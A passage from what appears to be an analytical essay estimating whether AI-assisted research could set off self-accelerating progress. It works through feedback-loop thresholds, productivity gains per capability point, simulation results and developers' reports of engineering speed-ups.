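Progress accelerates on its own if the product of the three numbers exceeds 1. The first is set to 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. The third is 6.5, from the slope above. For progress to accelerate, one more ECI point would then have to make research at least 15% more productive.

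The paper estimates that engineers' productivity rises by about 9% per ECI point. This spreads the fourfold increase that Anthropic's engineers reported from using Claude over the 16 ECI points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper calls the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. If the true increase was twofold, the result is about 4% per point.

If each ECI point raises research productivity by 9%, the loop amplifies a kernel gain only up to a limit. A kernel that makes training compute go 1% further raises the ECI by 0.065 points and research productivity by about 0.6%. That eventually makes algorithms 0.6% more efficient, which leads to another 0.3% gain in efficiency, and so on. The total gain, including the original 1%, levels off at about 2.4%.

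The conclusion is sensitive to the first number. The paper also cites an estimate, covering every stage of training, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough at 9%, though not at 4%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper predicts that the productivity gain per point will rise as models improve.

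Tadepalli reaches a similarly uncertain result by a different method. He finds that an acceleration requires AI both to do more kinds of tasks and to become more efficient at them. Efficiency alone leaves the tasks that humans still do as a bottleneck, while a wider range alone spreads the same compute over more tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he says this figure is not a probability. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them.

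His central estimate of the return on efficiency is 1.07, where anything below 1 is too little. The estimate rests partly on the fall in inference prices, which includes past kernel gains. If kernels supplied 12% of that fall, as in the earlier illustration, leaving them out would lower the estimate to about 1.0. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52, but it matters for a forecast that projects past growth into a period when utilisation may be close to its limit.

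Developers' own records give the most direct evidence of whether AI progress has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Yet Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. Both findings can be true if experiments, compute or the choice of what to try now limit research more than writing code does. Progress could also have sped up by a smaller lasting amount, such as 50%, without reaching Anthropic's twofold threshold.
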